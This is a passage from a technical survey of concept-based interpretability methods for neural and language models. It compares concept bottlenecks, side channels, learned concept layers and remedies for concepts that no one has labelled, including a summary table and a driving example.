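Other designers build a concept bottleneck into the language model. In the Text Bottleneck Models of 2024, a language model proposes concepts for classifying a text, and the classifier relies on those concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents Steerling, a language model whose bottleneck combines over 100,000 concepts by addition. Its developers aim for millions. Nobody can check that many concepts by hand, so the errors found in machine-made labels for image concepts become a more serious concern.

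No list of concepts can cover all of language, so some designs add an unlabelled side channel. As in image models, this channel may also carry information about the listed concepts. One design in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* removes that information through adversarial training. This makes corrections to the listed concepts more meaningful, but what the rest of the channel represents is still unknown.

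*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) uses no list of concepts. It learns concept dimensions at selected layers of a transformer and passes summaries of them to the part that makes the prediction. An auditor then knows where to look, but still has to find out what each dimension tracks, as with any other unit. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that developers should treat concepts as a basic design choice, like attention or tokenization. This would settle which units an explanation should use, but whether those units mean what their names suggest would still depend on the labels and the training.

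### When nobody can label the concept

The remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | Concept labels | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | Many | Annotation | Unlabelled combinations, leakage |
| Prototypes | A few per concept | Finding typical examples | Concepts that don't form clusters |
| Several tasks | None | Labels for every task | Concepts that no task separates |
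| Stricter rules | None | Expert knowledge | Confusions that the rules still allow |
| Reconstruction | None | A decoder | Swaps |
| Contrastive learning | None | Suitable altered copies | Swaps, some mergers |
| Entropy term | None | Very little | Swaps, wrong frequencies |
| Separate processing | None | An object detector | Consistent misreadings |
| bears | None | Training 5–10 extractors | Concepts stay wrong, and shared errors go unnoticed |
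| NeSyDM | None | More complex training | Concepts may stay wrong, with low confidence |
| Sparse weights | None | 100–1,000 times the computation | Wrong names, some mixed units |
| Learned concept layers | None | A changed architecture | Wrong names |

Before choosing a training method, a designer can estimate how many shortcuts a task allows. The program countrss, from the benchmark suite by Bortolotti and colleagues, turns the task into a logical formula and approximately counts its solutions. It requires the rule and the combinations in the training data, but not a trained model.

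Training on several tasks is the best option when people can't label a concept but can observe its consequences. Suppose nobody has labelled pedestrians, but there are records of what ambulance drivers did in emergencies, when the ambulance rule is to stop only for people. If the drivers followed that rule, training on both ordinary and emergency driving reduces the 27 remappings to the same four that pedestrian labels would leave, so "pedestrian" gets its intended meaning.

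If there are no such consequences to observe, reconstruction or contrastive learning can discourage mergers, and researchers can use bears or NeSyDM to find which concepts remain uncertain. The model may still swap concepts, but a few labels are enough to correct this if the concepts are otherwise intact. A concept that people don't have has no intended meaning to train towards. Sparse weights and learned concept layers may make its unit easier to find, but researchers then have to establish what the unit tracks by predicting its activations and effects on new inputs.
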